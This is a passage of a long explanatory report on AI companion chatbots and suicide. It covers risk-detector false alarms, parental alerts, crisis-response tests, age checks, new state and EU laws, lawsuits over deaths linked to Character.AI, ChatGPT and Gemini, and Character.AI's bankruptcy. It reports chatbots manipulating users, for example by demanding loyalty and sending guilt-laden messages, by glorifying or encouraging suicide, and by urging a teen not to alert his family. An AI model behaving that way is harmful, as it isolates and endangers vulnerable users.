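- share of flags that are correct: 28,500 / 228,200 = 12.5%

Only about one flag in eight is correct, and the detector still misses 1,500 people. Most flags are false alarms because wrongly flagging 1% of a very large group produces many more flags than correctly flagging 95% of a small one. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

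The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 1% of users were at risk, perhaps because companion apps attract more people in despair, about half of the same detector's flags would be correct. OpenAI's method must be more precise than this hypothetical one, or correct for its errors, because this detector would flag 1.1% of users rather than 0.15%. A company can reduce false alarms by raising the score needed for a flag, but it will then miss more people in danger.

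It can also add a second check. Suppose it asked flagged users a direct question and had a person read the answers, and this cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the correct flags. About 25,650 correct flags and 9,985 false ones would remain, so nearly three in four would be right. But the two checks together would miss 4,350 people instead of 1,500, and at five minutes a flag, reviewing the original 228,200 flags would take 475 reviewers a full working week.

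### When to alert parents or the police

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. An unnecessary hotline pop-up or question about suicide briefly irritates the user, so it makes sense to use both on weak evidence. An email to a parent can expose a teenager's sexuality or start an argument with the person they were writing about. A police visit can frighten someone who was only telling a story, and in the United States such visits have sometimes ended in injury or death. If the app in the example sent officers to every flagged user, about 200,000 of the visits would be mistakes.

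In August 2025 OpenAI reported imminent threats against other people to the police but did not report self-harm, citing the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. The next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities only if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. This sequence reserves the most drastic step for the cases with the most evidence.

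Tests in late 2026 suggest that alerts do not reliably reach parents. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes an experiment by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group. Its researchers linked four parent accounts to four ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds, waited at least a day and then used each teen account to ask the same 30 questions about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parent accounts had received nothing five days after the test ended.

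Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched that August, and judged it an "unacceptable risk" to children, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that most of the safeguards failed and that the service didn't alert parents when users talked about suicide. Brinsa reports that the group's testers did receive alerts, but only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and that on new accounts they could discuss suicide for up to an hour without triggering one.

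The delay may be deliberate. OpenAI's software only flags possible cases, and a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to contact the parent. Waiting for more evidence can spare families false alarms, but the warning would come too late for a child who first mentions suicide on the night he means to act. Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is cautious or the system is broken, because the evidence is one test of four accounts and doesn't show what the reviewers saw.

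### Tests of crisis responses

Many of these steps happen in the conversation itself, so researchers can test them with simulated users. One such test is VERA-MH, from the mental health company Spring Health. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a language model can grade chatbots as reliably as clinicians can. Other language models played ten invented users, whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate, in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians graded each conversation on whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and kept within the limits of an AI. A model then graded the same conversations by the same rules.

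The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The clinicians reached 0.77 with one another, and the model reached 0.81 with the clinicians' majority view. In an early version, described in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), the model matched the clinicians' ratings only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the question, and never used the most serious rating, which clinicians gave 7% of the time. The clinicians hardly agreed with each other then either, so clearer rules probably account for much of the improvement.

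*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports that general chatbots missed signs of risk in only 1.5% of the clinicians' ratings. But in 53.3% of ratings, the chatbot never clearly asked whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe, and gave advice without finding out how serious the problem was.

Spring Health built the test and employs the clinicians who checked it, some of whom found the simulated users' writing style only somewhat realistic. The grading models missed between 15% and 23% of the failures that most clinicians considered potentially harmful. They are accurate enough to compare two versions of a chatbot, but not to certify that one is safe. The clinicians disagreed with each other on a quarter of their ratings, and the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

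VERA-MH has so far covered general chatbots. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) compared several chatbot products, including companion apps. Most of the researchers work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Their six simulated users ranged from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, and each appeared at two stages, thinking about suicide and explicitly planning it. The researchers ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each on the public versions of six products, including three Character.AI characters. GPT-5.4 labelled each reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as glorifying suicide or discouraging professional care, and seven protective ones.

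| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps listened without judgement fairly often but seldom directed users to crisis help. Liao and colleagues found a referral rate of 5.4% for the apps and 82.9% for the general chatbots. The apps did worse as the danger grew. The Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations when the user was thinking about suicide, but in only 17% to 28% when the user was planning it. Harmful behaviours by "Best Friend" doubled from 10.6 to 21.2 per conversation. GPT-5.5 improved at the planning stage, as a crisis protocol requires.

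Grok, a general assistant, was about as harmful as the companion apps, which makes it harder to treat those apps as a separate class. It fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, but recognition does little good if the chatbot fails at the steps that follow.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but Liao and colleagues do not report checking GPT-5.4's labels against clinicians' labels, a check that Bentley and colleagues did make for their test. A third of the experts disputed the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most at the planning stage. A character called "Therapist" would tend to get that label just by playing its role. GPT-5.4 also labelled only the chatbots' replies, so a hotline pop-up outside the conversation may not have counted as a referral. Still, these problems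 do not easily explain a gap as wide as that between 85% and 10%, and the tests ran in mid-2026, well over a year after the company's first safety changes.

### Age checks, privacy and evasion

By then, Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to under-18s, so its replies to the teenage personas show what a minor might see after getting past the age check. It is unknown how many minors do. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, even good programs for estimating age from a face were off by about three years on average. These programs will pass some 16-year-olds and reject some 20-year-olds. A company that requires users to look well over 18 will catch more children, but it will also have to ask many young adults for identity documents.

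Collecting those documents creates a new privacy risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had attacked a contractor and might have obtained ID photos that about 70,000 users had submitted in disputes about their age. On a companion app, a leak could connect a user's face or name to sexual or suicidal conversations. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, told Nolan that Character Technologies had not explained how its checks would protect privacy.

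Estimating age from behaviour means that most users don't have to show identity documents, but the company must analyse everyone's activity. Platforms already collect much of this information. Georgetown Law (2025) examined Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI, and found that the ways a platform can tell that a user is a minor include self-declared ages and age-related data in network traffic. A company that uses such data to sell advertising or recommend characters has a weak privacy argument against using it to protect children.

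A check also doesn't keep minors from using a competitor's service. The law firm CMS writes that when Character.AI barred minors, several smaller developers set up services for the displaced teenagers and advertised them on social media. It describes these services as cheap to run and generally far less safe. If many teenagers moved to them, the ban would have protected Character Technologies more than it protected its former users, but nobody has published a count of how many did.

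### Time limits, romance bans and users who are cut off

Milder restrictions avoid some of these drawbacks. A nightly limit might have helped Setzer sleep. Users could easily dismiss the reminder Character.AI showed after an hour, although the company told Axios that teenagers would "eventually" be unable to. But a limit applies to each account separately, and Setzer had two accounts. It also doesn't change the chatbot's replies, and testers have received manipulative replies within four exchanges.

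A ban on romantic role-play with minors targets the content directly, and few people would defend sexual conversations with a 14-year-old. The 2025 tests showed that it is harder to enforce than a time limit, because the software has to recognise romance in a story that may never use the word. It would also leave other attachments in place, and a child can confide in a chatbot friend as easily as in a romantic one. In the Singapore comparison, "Best Friend" showed the largest increases in glorifying suicide, encouraging action and supplying harmful information when the user was planning suicide.

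Any of these measures can hurt people who are already attached to a chatbot. After the ban, WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quoted a 13-year-old who said she was "losing the memories I had with these bots" and another teenager who had cried for days. One used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. An expert quoted in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* warned of "a vulnerable time", because some suicidal behaviour had followed the sudden loss of a chatbot. Setzer's last week fits that description, although his parents had taken away his phone, so he lost more than the chatbot.

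This grief is a reason to give users warning and someone to talk to when removing a companion, but it doesn't justify leaving the companion in place. The company gave teenagers 27 days' notice and a shrinking daily time limit. That was gentler than Replika's overnight change in 2023, but nobody has shown that a gradual ending spares users much distress. Keeping out new teenage users prevents the attachment from forming, so the case for doing that is stronger than the case for abruptly cutting off existing users.

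Jain called the ban a "good first step" but objected that it left in place the design features that make people dependent, "not just for children, but also for people over 18". The Singapore tests support her objection, at least on crisis responses. Seven months after the ban, an adult in despair could still open a character called "Therapist", which rarely referred users to a human therapist.

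## September 2025 to December 2026: hearings, regulators and new laws

Character Technologies announced on 29 October 2025 that it would ban teenagers from chatting with its bots, a week before the country's first law on companion chatbots took effect in New York. Before that law, the company had largely decided for itself how to treat a suicidal user. Over the next year, several states passed stricter laws. Congress considered banning companion chatbots for minors but had not done so by December 2026.

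### Garcia's requests to the Senate

On 16 September 2025 Garcia testified before the Senate's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, whose chair was Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. Matthew Raine also testified. His 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Garcia asked Congress to:

- protect state laws on product liability and consumer protection
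- prohibit "romantic or sensual" chatbot output for children
- require age assurance, safety testing and crisis protocols
- stop companies from using trade secrecy to keep children's data from their parents
- make clear that the First Amendment is no defence for exploiting children through AI
- continue investigating the industry

Several of these requests came from her lawsuit. State product liability law had allowed her case to continue, and the company's trade-secret claim had kept her from reading her son's last messages. Congress could grant most of the requests by passing a law, but the courts decide what the First Amendment protects.

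Megan Garcia told the senators that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never said that he needed to talk to a human who could help. That may be true of the Daenerys character, but another character had suggested contacting family, friends or a suicide hotline in September 2023.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, had started an inquiry five days before the hearing. The FTC (2025) sent orders to Character Technologies, Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI under a power that lets it study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. The companies had to explain how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm before and after release, and use what people tell their chatbots. Outsiders had been unable to learn most of this about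 Character.AI.

In June 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that he expected the inquiry's report "sometime next year". Such studies usually take about five years, but Ferguson wanted this one finished sooner, before changes in the industry made it out of date. One of the seven companies, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

Ferguson also said he wanted to understand the market before bringing enforcement actions and would rely on existing rules against deception, unfairness and false advertising. The rules against deception fit possessive messages poorly, because a character can make a user feel guilty without making any false claim about the product. The unfairness rules fit better, but the FTC would have to show a substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits did not outweigh.

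### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's companion chatbot law on 13 October 2025. Its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that serve only for customer service, technical help or similar work, along with some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers. The law may also cover ChatGPT, because people don't use it only for work.

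A company must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It must also have a crisis protocol, publish the details and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, and must repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours.

The rule on sexual content is narrow. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from showing a minor sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Written role-play like that in Setzer's case could continue as long as the character gave no such instruction. The duties towards minors also depend on what the company knows about a user's age, which gives it a reason not to check.

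From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret on its own, because a high count could mean that many users are in danger or that the detector raises many false alarms.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A parent in Garcia's position would still have to show that the violation caused the injury, but would not have to persuade a judge that an app is a product.

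The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* reported that James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger" after industry pressure had weakened it. He had wanted a stricter bill, AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed the day he signed SB 243 because he feared it could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. Others thought even SB 243 went too far, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* lists industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation among the opponents of an early version.

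### New York's first companion law

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). Under *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (New York Legislature, 2025), a company must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. It must also tell the user, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, that they are not communicating with a human, though the opening notice is required only once a day.

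The law has no special rules for minors. Its definition of a companion is narrower than California's, covering only systems that remember past sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. This exemption may cover the general assistants that far more people use.

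Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day that go to a suicide prevention fund. If a violation had lasted from Setzer's first day on the app to his last, 321 days by the complaint's dates, the maximum penalty would have been about $4.8 million. The complaint estimates Character.AI's running costs at $30 million a month, so that penalty would equal about five days of those costs.

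Governor Kathy Hochul wrote to AI companies in November 2025 to remind them of New York's new law on AI chatbots, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). In the Singapore tests of mid-2026, companion apps still rarely referred suicidal users to crisis help, though companies could have applied New York's rules only to users in New York.

### The state laws of 2026

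Other states soon followed. By June 2026, MLex had counted at least seven that restricted how chatbots interact with minors, including Idaho, Oregon, Washington, Connecticut and Colorado. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that 12 states had some kind of consumer chatbot safety law by July. The two most far-reaching laws came that autumn, again from California and New York.

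Newsom signed California's law on 10 September. It requires companies to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. LaCasse reports that it also prohibits emotionally manipulative behaviour and requires better parental controls. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, adds that the new laws limit chatbot sessions. A separate law places a four-year ban on chatbot toys for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon.

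New York's second law, which Hochul signed on 28 October, regulates what chatbots say. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that it prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18. A chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions or has an actual relationship with the child. It may not flatter the child, produce sexually explicit material or encourage secrecy. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists "emotional appeals" among the prohibited features in the bill the legislature passed.

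The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Companies must offer more than one way to check a user's age, including one that needs no government ID, and delete the age data afterwards. Hochul also said chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's mental health. That protects privacy, but it could conflict with crisis protocols that use notes about earlier suicidal remarks to interpret later ones.

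Governments have also used older laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of violating consumer protection law by harming children and deceiving adults.

### The GUARD Act and the fight over state laws

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, the day before Character.AI announced its own ban. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office, the bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves. As introduced, the bill set fines of up to $100,000 per offence.

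The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, though members acknowledged that it would struggle to become law. The full Senate had still not voted on it in late June. On 30 November, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) noted that no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it.

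Other senators proposed less drastic rules. A July bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported. The House passed its own children's online safety package in June, but several senators called it "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In August a Senate committee approved four competing proposals, some of which covered chatbots.

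Meanwhile, the White House and its allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override such laws, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The order could not repeal state laws, and it directed officials not to seek federal legislation overriding state child-safety protections. MLex reported in June 2026 that efforts to block state regulation were faltering, especially on chatbots.

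### The European Union, Italy and Australia

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems for users of any age. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

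Both prohibitions are hard to apply to companion chatbots. A regulator must show that the system materially distorted someone's behaviour and caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to. A single message such as "You're leaving already?" would hardly qualify, and studies of whole relationships have found small average effects. The Act recognises that harm can build up over time, but Krook doubts that it will prevent harm from prolonged conversations with chatbots.

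The word "purposefully" creates another difficulty, because training can make a model clingy without anyone at the company intending it. The Act partly addresses this by covering a system's effects as well as its objectives. The rule on vulnerabilities does not contain the word, so it probably fits the case of a lonely 14-year-old better.

Older or more specific rules have been easier to use. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million over Replika, partly because the app lacked effective age checks. The authority did not have to prove that the chatbot had manipulated anyone. In Australia, industry codes in force since March 2026 require companion services to keep sexual and self-harm material from children, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

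### What the laws would have required in 2023 and 2024

Setzer lived in Florida, so the California and New York laws would not have protected him directly. The table covers a hypothetical case in which each rule had applied in Florida since April 2023.

| Rule | What the company would have had to do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Suggest a break every three hours and refer him to a crisis service when he wrote about suicide | Allows most written sexual role-play |
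| New York's first law | Tell him daily that the character was not human, and refer him to a crisis service | No special protection for minors |
| California's 2026 law | Assess the risks to children, pass an audit and limit his sessions | Depends on how demanding the audit is |
| New York's second law | Check his age and keep romance, emotional appeals and sexual content out of the replies | Fails if he passes as an adult |
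| GUARD Act (proposed) | Keep him off companion chatbots | Fails if he passes as an adult |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Avoid manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Harm and distortion are hard to prove |

The two 2025 laws would have mattered most in the winter of 2023–24, when Setzer told the Daenerys character plainly that he was thinking of killing himself. They would have required the company to refer him to a crisis service. He might have ignored the referral, as he had dismissed an earlier suggestion of a hotline.

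SB 243 requires a protocol for preventing suicide content. Under that law, the reply "That's not a reason not to go through with it" would have been strong evidence against the company, but it would not have proved that the company had no protocol, because even a reasonable one can fail once.

Neither law would clearly have required a referral on Setzer's last night. The duty arises only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and in the published messages he wrote about coming home. The public court filing redacts one message, which could change this if he openly stated his intention in it.

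The disclosures would have added little to the disclaimer that Character.AI already displayed. A notice that Dany was not human would have contradicted Setzer's belief in her more directly, but months of affectionate messages supported that belief.

New York's second law would have covered much more of the chat record, including the character's demand for loyalty, which implied a relationship, and "I would die if I lost you", which was an emotional appeal. It would probably also have prohibited the guilt-laden replies in which the character tried to talk Setzer out of suicide. The company would have needed to replace those replies with a better response, because only deleting them could have left him with less discouragement than he got.

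Only the GUARD Act would have prevented the relationship altogether, and only if the age check worked. In April 2023 Setzer had no attachment to the app and might have given up if he had been blocked. A ban that took effect later, when he was already getting around his parents' restrictions, would have been much harder to enforce.

### Disclosure, a ban or a duty of care

A law that requires only disclosure costs companies little and leaves users free to choose. Setzer's case is strong evidence that disclosure is not enough for a teenager already attached to a chatbot. It may work better before someone starts using an app, when a warning can still affect whether they use it.

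A ban for minors is the simplest way to prevent such attachments. ITIF, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, objects in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that the ban would infringe free speech, repeat the worst features of existing age-verification laws and exclude parents from the decision. It also argues that companions can help minors as therapists, tutors or coaches. The Record reports in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's wording too broad.

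The free speech objection has a solid precedent in *Brown*, the video game case that Character Technologies cited in its defence. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors. Supporters of a ban can answer that the Court has long let states keep sexual material from children, and that in 2025 it upheld age checks for pornographic websites. Those rulings on sexual material support a ban on sexual role-play with minors better than a ban on every chatbot that offers friendship. Judge Conway's refusal in May 2025 to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that stage helps supporters only a little, because no higher court has reviewed it.

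The objection about parents is weaker in this case because Setzer's parents did not know the app existed, so they had no decision to make. If the law had required their consent, they would have learned about the app and could have made the choice themselves. Such a law would also have needed an age check, which raises the privacy problem. New York's requirement to delete age data reduces that problem but does not remove it.

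Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, prefers a duty of care that would require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their chatbots and publish the results. The group argues that companies can easily withdraw voluntary safeguards, and that courts could hold companies accountable when prevention failed. Conway had already allowed Garcia's negligence claims to proceed on a similar idea of foreseeable risk, so the duty would mainly add testing before anyone got hurt. Engineers at Google knew years earlier that chatbots missed hints about suicide, so a competent test of Character.AI should have included phrases like "come home".

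A duty of care is flexible, but companies may not know in advance what it requires. It also raises free speech problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of an earlier California law that required online services to report on the risk of children seeing harmful content and plan how to reduce it. California's new risk assessments could face the same free speech objection, although a company is better placed to judge text its own model generates than posts by strangers.

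New York's list of prohibited features looks more precise, but Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." For example, praise for a good essay could count as flattery. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, urged Hochul to sign it unchanged. It responded to industry pressure by stressing that lawmakers, the attorney general and children's advocates had written the bill, which answers the charge of industry influence but leaves Gluck's question open.

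Companies have meanwhile sought legal definitions that would exempt some of their key products, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026). An exemption for general assistants would leave most of the market outside the laws.

Most of the stricter American rules also protect only users under 18. The Belgian man who died after talking to Eliza on Chai in 2023 was in his thirties. Under New York's laws, he would have seen a daily notice that Eliza was not human and, if the app had detected his suicidal thoughts, a referral to a crisis service.

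## August 2025 to December 2026: later lawsuits, the settlement and the bankruptcy

The new laws came too late for families whose children had already been harmed, and they offered little to adults. Both groups had to sue, as Garcia had, and they were soon suing the makers of general assistants as well as Character Technologies.

### Other families against Character Technologies

Two Texas families sued the company in December 2024, seven weeks after Garcia did. One had a teenage son with autism, who survived. His mother testified as Jane Doe at the same Senate hearing as Garcia. She said in her statement (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025) that he stopped eating and bathing, lost 20 pounds, had daily panic attacks and injured himself in front of his siblings. When she took his phone to look for an explanation, he attacked her.

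The family alleges that when he complained about limits on his screen time, a character replied that it was not surprised when children killed their parents. Such a reply would set a child against his family much more directly than any of the published messages to Setzer. Doe also told the senators that the company had pushed her case towards private arbitration. The company relied on terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100.

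Three more families sued in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. One complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025), alleges that the app's makers "slapped a safe for kids rating on it".

The Montoya case concerns Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023, about three months before Setzer. She had confided mainly in a character called Hero, which acted as a friend rather than a lover. Her parents allege that she repeatedly told Hero she felt suicidal, that it never referred her to anyone who could help, and that other characters had sexual conversations with her. If their account is right, a ban on romance alone would not have affected her conversations with Hero.

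### Lawsuits over ChatGPT and Gemini

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and they say it became his closest confidant. ChatGPT was not playing a character, and OpenAI had not sold it as a companion. According to their complaint, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family might find it and stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to, and suggested making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you." Discouraging a suicidal boy from alerting his family isolates him, regardless of why the chatbot did it.

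OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it. The referrals distinguish his case from the Character.AI cases, but they don't make up for the reply about his family.

That same month, lawyers who had represented Garcia filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Six concerned adults.

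The lawsuit over Google's Gemini also concerns an adult, but it resembles Setzer's case much more closely. Joel Gavalas sued Google in March 2026 over the suicide of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. Jonathan had begun using Gemini for tasks such as shopping and planning trips. According to the complaint, he came to believe that it was conscious, that it was his wife, and that he could join it by leaving his body, which the chatbot called "transference". Setzer had similarly written of "shifting" to Dany's world. Google answered that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Jonathan to a crisis line many times. If so, telling users that they are talking to an AI can fail to protect adults as well as children.

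| Case | Person harmed | Role of the chatbot | Where the case stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Boy of 14, died | Romantic companion | Settled |
| Texas families | Boy of 17 and girl of 11, survived | Various characters | Settled |
| Montoya | Girl of 13, died | Friend and confidant | Settled |
| Raine | Boy of 16, died | General assistant that became a confidant | OpenAI denied liability in November 2025 |
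| Gavalas | Man of 36, died | General assistant that became a romantic partner | Filed in March 2026, disputed by Google |

The type of product affects the legal arguments. Character Technologies could compare its characters to those in novels and games, while OpenAI and Google would struggle to describe advice to a schoolboy as fiction. But hundreds of millions of people use assistants for work and study, which makes it harder for the families to argue that the whole product is unreasonably dangerous. They have a better chance with narrower claims about particular features, such as safeguards that weaken in long conversations.

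### The settlement

In January 2026, court filings showed that Garcia had agreed in principle to settle with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled the four other family cases, from Texas, Colorado and New York. Garcia's Florida case stayed on the docket for months afterwards. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the case was settled and dismissed in October, which probably refers to the court's final paperwork rather than a second agreement.

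The parties to the settlement did not disclose how much the defendants paid, how Google and Character Technologies divided the cost, or whether either company promised to change anything. A trial would probably have depended on the message Setzer sent minutes before his death, so the settlement also removed the most likely occasion for publishing it.

No court decided whether Character.AI was defective, whether it contributed to Setzer's death or whether its characters' replies are protected speech. Judge Conway's order of May 2025 only let the case continue. The settlement does not prove that the defendants were at fault, since companies often settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Garcia also had reasons to settle, because she faced a hard argument about causation and probably years of appeals over free speech. Google still denies any part in developing Character.AI's products,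 according to Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*.

### Kentucky's lawsuit and the other states

A private settlement does not stop a state from suing. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies the same month, with many of his specific allegations blacked out. He accused the company of designing products to entice children and putting engagement ahead of their wellbeing. According to Horwitz, he also called the company's products defective and alleged that the app encouraged suicide, self-injury, isolation and psychological manipulation. In a privacy claim described by Jones, Kentucky also alleges that the company failed to get parents' consent for children under 13, used what minors disclosed about their feelings to improve its model, and concealed that it was doing so.

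Coleman can win on claims like these without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death, the hardest part of Garcia's case. He can seek penalties and a change in the company's conduct by showing that it misled consumers or broke privacy law.

On 7 October 2026, Coleman refiled the complaint without the redactions. It cites chats that Kentucky dates to 2025. In one, a chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended starvation. In another, a chatbot encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. The filing also cites a March 2025 email to the company's help centre, in which a user reported that a chatbot had turned aggressive, called the user "just a kid who have mental illness" and urged suicide.

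The transcripts are hard to assess because, as Horwitz notes, it isn't clear how the chats came about. A real child or an investigator might have written the user's side, and some characters on the app were designed to be cruel. Kentucky says at least some of the users were children but does not give every user's age. But if the dates are right, these replies came after the company introduced its separate model for teenagers.

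The email matters more for liability than the transcripts do, because it suggests someone told the company about such a reply. Negligence and failure-to-warn claims depend heavily on what a company knew and when. One complaint does not show how many others the help centre received or how its staff handled them, but Kentucky could seek those records.

Colin Adams, who became Character.AI's chief executive after Garcia sued, told the bankruptcy court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). Several of those investigations followed the lawsuit over Setzer's death, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), and Garcia's settlement could not end them.

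### Why the company went bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky's new filing. The timing is probably a coincidence, since the company had signed a related agreement with Disney in September.

The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). KQED reports that Adams, in a sworn declaration, cited high legal costs, the struggle to become profitable, and potential investors' worries about litigation.

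Other accounts of the court papers put more weight on the company's business problems. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and attributes the failure to high development costs. In an application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company listed its high costs first, followed by "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

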